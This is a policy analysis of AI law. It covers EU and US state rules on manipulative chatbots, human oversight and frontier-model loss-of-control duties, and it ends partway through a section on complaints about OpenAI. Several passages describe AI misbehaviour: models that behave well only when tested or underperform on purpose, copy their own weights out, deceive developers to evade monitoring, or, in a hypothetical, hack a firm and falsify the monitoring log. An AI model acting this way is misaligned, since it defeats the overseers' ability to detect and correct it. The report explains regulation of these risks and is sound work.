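Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. A company that breaks it faces the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

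Suppose a companion chatbot sends a lonely 15-year-old guilt-inducing messages whenever he tries to log off. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator acting against its maker would have to show four things, and a plausible causal link between the last three:

- The company put the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
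- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aimed to distort the boy's behavior materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behavior caused someone significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Sales records settle the first point. The second is easier to prove than it sounds, because the Commission doesn't require that any human intended the manipulation. A model may pick up guilt-tripping from its training data, or learn it because people reward it during training. But the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions, so a company can argue that the exemption applies.

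The third point requires comparing what the boy did with what he would otherwise have done. Consumer law, which the Commission takes as a guide, requires only that a practice be likely to distort a decision. That helps the regulator, but the regulator must still distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the factors that count in assessing harm, including severity, cumulative effects, duration and the victim's vulnerability. A year of lost sleep might be enough, but no one has set a minimum.

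The regulator could also use the related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also requires material distortion and significant harm, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that officials often consider risks unacceptable for children that they would tolerate for adults. A grieving 40-year-old would have to rely on the general ban, since grief is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

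The ban's weakness is that violations are hard to prove, and the Commission adds that officials should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that learns to recognize when it is being evaluated, and behaves well only then, may count as deceptive if it is likely to cause significant harm. A ban meant to protect people's choices could therefore also cover some cases of loss of control.

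### California's rules for companion chatbots

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and asks for much less judgment. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Its main provisions are:

- The operator must disclose clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human.
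- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.
- The operator may not run the chatbot at all without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol.
- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

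From July 2027, operators must also report the number of crisis referrals they make each year. An enforcer can check nearly all of this from logs and a website. Disputes will probably be about scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may struggle to tell when repeated conversations become a "sustained" relationship, particularly for general-purpose chatbots.

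A rule with a precise number can still protect people very little. If the three hours in SB 243 run from the start of each session, a girl who chats for two hours and 45 minutes every night never gets a reminder, though she spends about 1,000 hours a year with the chatbot. The law also doesn't forbid the guilt-inducing messages.

California's legislature addressed both problems in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI supported the bill.

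The statute *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits children by default to one hour of chatbot use per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change the settings. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of fourteen things with a child, such as discouraging breaks, claiming to be conscious, or expressing romantic interest. They must also determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections, so they can no longer defend themselves by saying they didn't know a user was a child. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

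Some parts are weaker than what came before. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute lets them offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead. The notice that the chatbot is an AI need only recur "periodically". A child who sues must prove actual harm, and the statute sets no minimum damages. An earlier version on the CalMatters site (2026) would have given operators an outcome duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages, but legislators removed both provisions.

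As written, Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in the protections specific to children. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder, but sets no date for the deletion. Under California's usual rule, the deletion therefore takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the new safeguards start on 1 July. The self-harm protocol continues for all users during the gap.

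### New York and the other states

New York's prohibitions go further than California's. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, as Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation. From 1 January 2027 an operator breaks the law if its chatbot flatters a minor, expresses personal opinions, implies that it has a relationship with the child, or uses personal matters it learned more than twelve hours earlier. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation without proving that the child was harmed. Operators may not rely on a user's word that she is an adult, though they may accept her word that she is a minor.

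A saved transcript could be enough to show some of these breaches, but other prohibitions are loosely worded. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." For example, "Your essay is excellent" might be flattery or an honest grade. California's version, which targets praise "disproportionate to the context", gives a court more guidance.

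CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argued that the bill would effectively eliminate AI tutoring that adapts to the student and could push minors toward foreign or underground services. It wanted the bill's protection to end at age 13. The tutoring objection has some basis, because the bill forbids a chatbot to imply a "professional relationship" or an authority role with a minor. A chatbot that says "I'm your math tutor" could violate it. The age limit is a much weaker proposal, because it would exclude the teenagers whose cases prompted these laws.

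Most other states have chosen disclosure and crisis protocols. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by June, though its list names eleven and includes California, which acted in 2025. The reminder rules differ:

| How often the chatbot must remind users | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
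| Every three hours, minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Washington bars chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, including asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and those in Idaho and Nebraska take effect on 1 July 2027, according to WashU Law.

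Congress has done much less. The People-First Chatbot Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would make companies disable harmful design features for minors and run monthly safety assessments. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* predicted that almost none of that month's AI bills would pass. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under their general consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

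Laws limit chatbots most strictly when the user is a minor. For adults, they mostly require disclosures, and a crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts. An operator can detect a user's age or a message about suicide, and a court can check either afterwards. Neither the limits for minors nor the crisis referral applies to a lonely adult who slowly gives up his friends for a chatbot. In most of these states, the operator has to give him at most a reminder every few hours.

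### Requiring a human in the loop

Laws that address AI autonomy usually require a person to be involved in the decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's accuracy rules, these requirements won't apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, until December 2027.

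Article 14 has one numerical requirement. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric trait, nobody may act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Legislators allowed exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are the most likely uses.

Some US states bar AI from making the final decision in certain fields. California's SB 1120, a 2024 health insurance statute, reserves decisions about whether care is medically necessary to licensed physicians and other qualified clinicians. Illinois banned AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A breach is obvious when no clinician approved a denial letter, but harder to detect when a clinician approves everything. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected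 more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account.

Courts can deal with token human review if they examine whether the person who signed off on a decision actually made it. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

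Military rules on human control are the oldest and vaguest. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it became a main theme of United Nations talks a year later. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition and no place in international humanitarian law. The United States has criticized it as subjective and ambiguous.

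Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, sets a vague standard for human oversight of autonomous weapons. The weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It is more concrete about procedure. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

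| Rule | What would show a breach | What would be hard to show | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A system with no way to stop or override it | That oversight was possible but ineffective | National authorities |
| California's SB 1120 | A denial that no clinician approved | That the clinician did not really decide | State insurance regulators |
| Pentagon directive | A weapon fielded without the required review | That the level of judgment was not "appropriate" | Officials inside the department |

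The directive is also internal policy, which a later secretary can rewrite, and the AI Act excludes military systems.

None of these rules measures how much a machine does alone. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes counting the consecutive actions an AI agent takes without human intervention. If experience shows that sequences of up to, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow 100 and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. A regulator could check the count from logs, which is an advantage over a requirement that oversight be "appropriate". But the law would have to define an action, because an agent that writes and launches a program has taken two actions, or thousands if the program's own steps count.

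### Do human overseers catch errors?

Laws often don't protect human autonomy and oversight. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists were doing their normal work, but in an experiment rather than a clinic.

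Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the presence of a human makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the clerk who used it. Article 14 does mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, and awareness may not do much to prevent it.

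Oversight can be tested like any other safety measure. Airport security agencies project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and record how many the screeners notice. A hospital could plant 300 wrong recommendations in its dosing software's output over a year and count how many its pharmacists stop. If they stopped 240, the catch rate would be 80%, and a regulator could set a minimum. Green's own proposal is similar in spirit, requiring an agency to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

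Testing overseers with planted errors is the most promising way to turn "effective" oversight into a standard that a company can fail. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and overseers who know about the test may be more alert. The method also needs someone who knows the right answer, so it suits drug doses better than asylum claims or decisions to fire a weapon.

### Dependence and lost skills

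Overseers may also get worse with time. In a 2025 study at four Polish colonoscopy centers, Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a rule that keeps a doctor in charge gradually becomes less effective as doctors come to depend on the AI they are supposed to correct.

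Legislators name the loss of human autonomy as a harm but almost never regulate it, and few documents in the federal count had detailed measures on human agency. The closest thing to a duty is in the chatbot laws, such as California's requirement to take reasonable measures against encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. No comparable rule covers adults who no longer write, navigate or diagnose without AI. The AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't cover them either, because people can come to depend on a tool that is convenient without being deceptive.

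Dependence on AI is hard to regulate because it develops gradually and the person affected usually likes the product, but a law can still require people to maintain their skills. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly passengers, and an inspector can verify that from a logbook. A medical board could require that doctors who use AI read some scans without it each year, and it could publish how well they do.

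## What must developers do about loss of control under the laws now in force?

Rules on human oversight rely on a system stopping when a person decides to stop it, and loss of control means that it doesn't. Legislators have recently begun to impose duties concerning this risk on developers of frontier models. Such duties apply today under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. New York and Illinois have enacted statutes that start to apply on 1 January 2027.

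### Competing definitions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reviewed the definitions of loss of control in use and found no consensus. Definitions from older industries do not help much, since the term can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation and a stranger getting access to personal data in cybersecurity.

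One of the main disagreements about what counts as loss of control of AI is whether people can regain it. The EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act, treats loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, which some 30 governments commissioned from a panel of experts, uses the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

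Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server, and its developer needs three days to find and delete the copy. The developer lost control for three days under the Code's definition, but probably never lost it under the Report's, because it had a way to regain control.

Other definitions vary in how capable the system must be. Some researchers write as if loss of control requires a machine more intelligent than humans. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which would cover a shop's chatbot that offers an unauthorized discount.

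Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead of one definition:

- Deviation: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control: an event of the greatest possible severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

The degrees are based on twelve scenarios from the literature, plotted by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The plot uses economic damage as a proxy for both, so it can't really separate a brief disaster from a mild problem that lasts for years. The vocabulary is still useful for reading laws. A reporting duty that applied only to strict loss of control would be worthless, because nobody would be left to file the report, so legislators have to attach duties to the lesser degrees or to warning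 signs.

### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train initially and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune is over the limit. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

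Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
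- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The last item puts loss of control into the operative text of a statute, so legislators don't confine it to preambles. But evasion counts only when it could foreseeably lead to harm on the stated scale. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

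The legislature included "loss of control" in the list of incidents that developers must report, but it did not define that term or "control". A court would have to decide whether the model's three days on a rented server count as loss of control.

### A framework built on the developer's own thresholds

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. They include applying safeguards, protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft, and deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. One topic directly concerns loss of control, and for it the developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight.

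Another topic is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models with dangerous capabilities. The legislature did not set these thresholds or require an official to approve them. One developer could call a model dangerous if it copies itself to an outside server in 10% of trials, and another could choose 90%. Both would comply if they published their figures and followed their own rules.

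Developers must follow their own frameworks, and the attorney general can sue those that break their commitments. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise not to release any model above its 10% threshold without a particular safeguard than to show that it broke a promise to "weigh the evidence carefully."

Developers can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days, but the text does not require them to publish it before acting on it. A developer could therefore raise its threshold on the first of the month, release a model that the old threshold would have stopped, and explain the change on the thirtieth. Journalists and rivals would probably notice, which is some deterrent, but the attorney general might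 have no case.

### What developers must report when nothing has gone wrong

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any.

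The reports on internal use matter more for loss of control, since a model might evade its developer before any customer has used it. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public can't see these summaries, because the legislature exempted them from California's public records law. The developer only has to summarize assessments it has made.

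A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not make them about its compliance with its framework. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

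### Four incidents, three of which require harm

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
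4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The third item applies only if someone is injured, though a broken arm would be enough. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused $300 million of damage to banks without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it under the third item. It probably wouldn't have to under the second either, because the damage is less than $1 billion, although a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk had begun to materialize.

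Deception of the developer is the only reportable incident that requires no harm, so it is the only one that could work as an early warning. But it is reportable only if the developer detects that its model is deceiving it and decides that the deception demonstrates a higher risk of an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Two honest companies could reach different conclusions from the same logs.

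The exception for tests is sensible, because companies regularly set up situations to see whether a model will deceive them, and a duty to report each time it does would penalize the companies that test most. But the exception also means that California officials may not hear about the clearest evidence of deception until a summary appears in a transparency report.

An injury requirement is easy to verify, and it prevents reports of trivial malfunctions from burying the serious ones. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. But the requirement excludes most of what they call deviations and some bounded losses of control.

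When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The wording is flawed because this faster deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If a model takes over a hospital's ventilation system and someone may die tonight, the event is not yet a loss-of-control incident because no one has died or been injured, though any responsible developer would call the hospital anyway.

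### Whistleblowers and penalties

Much of the evidence of a breach would be inside the company, so the legislature protected the employees most likely to have it. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the statute. Engineers who build the model but have no safety role aren't covered, though California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report lawbreaking.

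If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. Only the attorney general can recover it, and can do so for a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws set no clear daily cap on continuing violations, so the total could exceed $1 million.

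The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A startup with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still report incidents, but it faces no penalty under the statute if it doesn't. By the five-question test, the duty is concrete for large companies but has almost no force for small ones, unless a prosecutor can use another law. An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

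### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act

New York's governor signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are the same as California's, so it has the same gap for escapes that injure nobody. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion, as California's term "discovering" may allow.

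The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no comparable power. Before building, releasing or running such a model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. But the amendment removed the special whistleblower protections and the yearly audit that were in the version the governor signed in December 2025.

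On 6 July 2026, Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law of this kind to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

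The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

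This design avoids one weakness of New York City's bias audits, which some employers paid for and then did not publish. But developers still set their own thresholds. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether a 90% threshold was reasonable, so a careful audit could find no violations even if the framework is lax.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
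| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
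| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since a company that sells a frontier model will sell it in all three states. This probably makes 72 hours the effective deadline for incident reports from January 2027.

### The EU's duties and the Code of Practice

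The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026.

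Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention loss of control. A recital, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, refers to unintended problems of control over models. The Code of Practice is more specific. According to CSET, its signatories must always assess the risk of loss of control, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what signatories do about each risk. They develop scenarios for how it could happen, test the model, estimate the risk, and define risk tiers. For the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and commits to proceed with development, sale or use only if it is.

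The signatory still chooses the tiers, as a California developer chooses its thresholds. But it has to justify them in a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For every relevant evaluation, the report must include the results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. California's office gets only a summary. A competent official could use the European report to form an independent opinion about whether the risk is acceptable.

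The Code also requires signatories to protect their model weights against "insider threats", which it defines to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees. One example is a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Code's definition of deception includes a model deliberately underperforming when it detects that it is being tested.

Signing the Code is optional. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting call it a "voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it doesn't provide the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards give. A company that declines to sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Act's binding text doesn't mention loss of control, which is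 named in the voluntary Code. A non-signatory could therefore argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk of its model, but this would contradict the Commission's own Code.

The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

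South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks over the system's lifetime and to manage safety incidents. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in 2025, discusses loss of control but is not binding.

### One break-in under four regimes

Suppose a large frontier developer sells a model in the United States and Europe. It gives the model new hacking tools and tests it as an agent in what engineers believe is a sealed network. A configuration mistake leaves the network connected to the internet. The agent breaks into the servers of an outside logistics firm and copies its customer records. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices and shuts the agent down. Nobody is hurt, and the agent did nothing to hide its actions.

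The developer has nothing to report in California. No one took the model's weights, and the agent did not deceive its developer. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the damage is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Even if the episode counts as loss of control, which is doubtful because the engineer could stop the agent at once, it caused no injury. New York and Illinois copied the definitions, so the developer has nothing to report there either, despite their shorter deadlines.

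A signatory of the EU's Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved, which means by Saturday 6 March. The report must cover the chain of events, the affected firm and the signatory's response. The signatory must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. It could dispute whether the breach was "serious", but that would be hard to argue when a firm's customer records were copied.

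The duties of a company that hasn't signed are less clear. The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't list hacking. A regulator could argue that copying customer records breaches the right to data protection, and the company would then have to report "without undue delay", though the Act doesn't set a number of days.

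The result in the American states would change if the agent also rewrote the log that its developer's monitoring software reads, or if the outside firm were a chemical plant and the intrusion opened a valve, burning a worker.

| Regime | Break-in only | Agent also falsifies its developer's log | Break-in burns a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, if this counts as loss of control |
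| New York | No report | Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on 4 March, on the same condition | Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on 4 March, on the same condition |
| Illinois | No report | Emergency agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 4 March, on the same condition | Emergency agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 4 March, on the same condition |
| EU, for signatories of the Code | AI Office by 6 March, if the breach is serious | AI Office by 6 March, if the breach is serious | AI Office by 6 March for a serious breach, or 16 March for the injury alone if serious |

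In the second column, the exception for tests probably wouldn't help the developer, because the developer was testing whether the agent could hack, not whether it would deceive the developer's engineers. A developer that designed the test to measure both could claim the exception.

Other laws partly fill the gap in the first column. If the logistics firm finds out about the theft, it may have to notify its customers or a privacy regulator. A safety employee who thinks the episode reveals a catastrophic danger could report it to California's attorney general and would be protected from retaliation. The developer might also mention the break-in in its next quarterly summary if it assesses the episode as a catastrophic risk from internal use. None of these laws requires the developer to tell the logistics firm or any American official what happened.

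The Code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. If near misses suggest that a model's risks may not be acceptable, the signatory must reassess its framework and update its report on the model. The American definitions don't include near misses. That is a serious omission for loss of control, because most of the useful evidence will come from small failures in which an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't and people catch it in time.

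### Is any of this an outcome duty?

Nearly all of these duties are procedural. Developers must write a framework, publish reports, send summaries, disclose incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor. A developer can do all of this on time and still release a model that escapes its control. The laws also ban false statements and retaliation against employees, but these bans don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

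In the American laws, the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks comes closest to an outcome duty. If a developer publishes a commitment not to release a model above a stated level of risk, the attorney general can enforce it. But the developer decides whether to make that commitment and can later change it.

New York's law, as signed in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the March amendment deleted the ban before it took effect. The ban would have given the state grounds to object to a release, though courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, perhaps only after a disaster.

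In Europe, the commitment to proceed only if risks are acceptable is worded as a duty to achieve an outcome, but it is voluntary, and signatories define "acceptable" for themselves. The Article 55 duty to "mitigate" systemic risks is binding but doesn't specify how far to reduce them. Still, the Commission has a power that the three state laws don't give any American official. If its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Such an order would turn a general duty into a specific one for a single company.

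## Have developers met the frontier-safety duties so far?

The largest developers have met the simplest of these duties, which is to publish a plan. Whether they follow their plans is disputed, and by early December 2026 no court or regulator appeared to have ruled on this under SB 53 or the AI Act.

Anthropic was the first to publish a compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Other companies had written similar documents without a legal duty to do so. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI published a plan meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

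In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers credited five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. But they wrote that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

Outsiders can't check compliance with the other duties as easily. Developers send their summaries of internal-use risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The office must publish an annual report on safety incidents from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that, because the law has no systematic way to verify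 compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which is roughly what happened in the first year.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public accusation in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards called for in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy OpenAI wrote in 2023 and revised in April 2025. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and for models with that rating, the policy called for safeguards against behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

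In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's position that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said this model did not meet both conditions. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and staff judgment.

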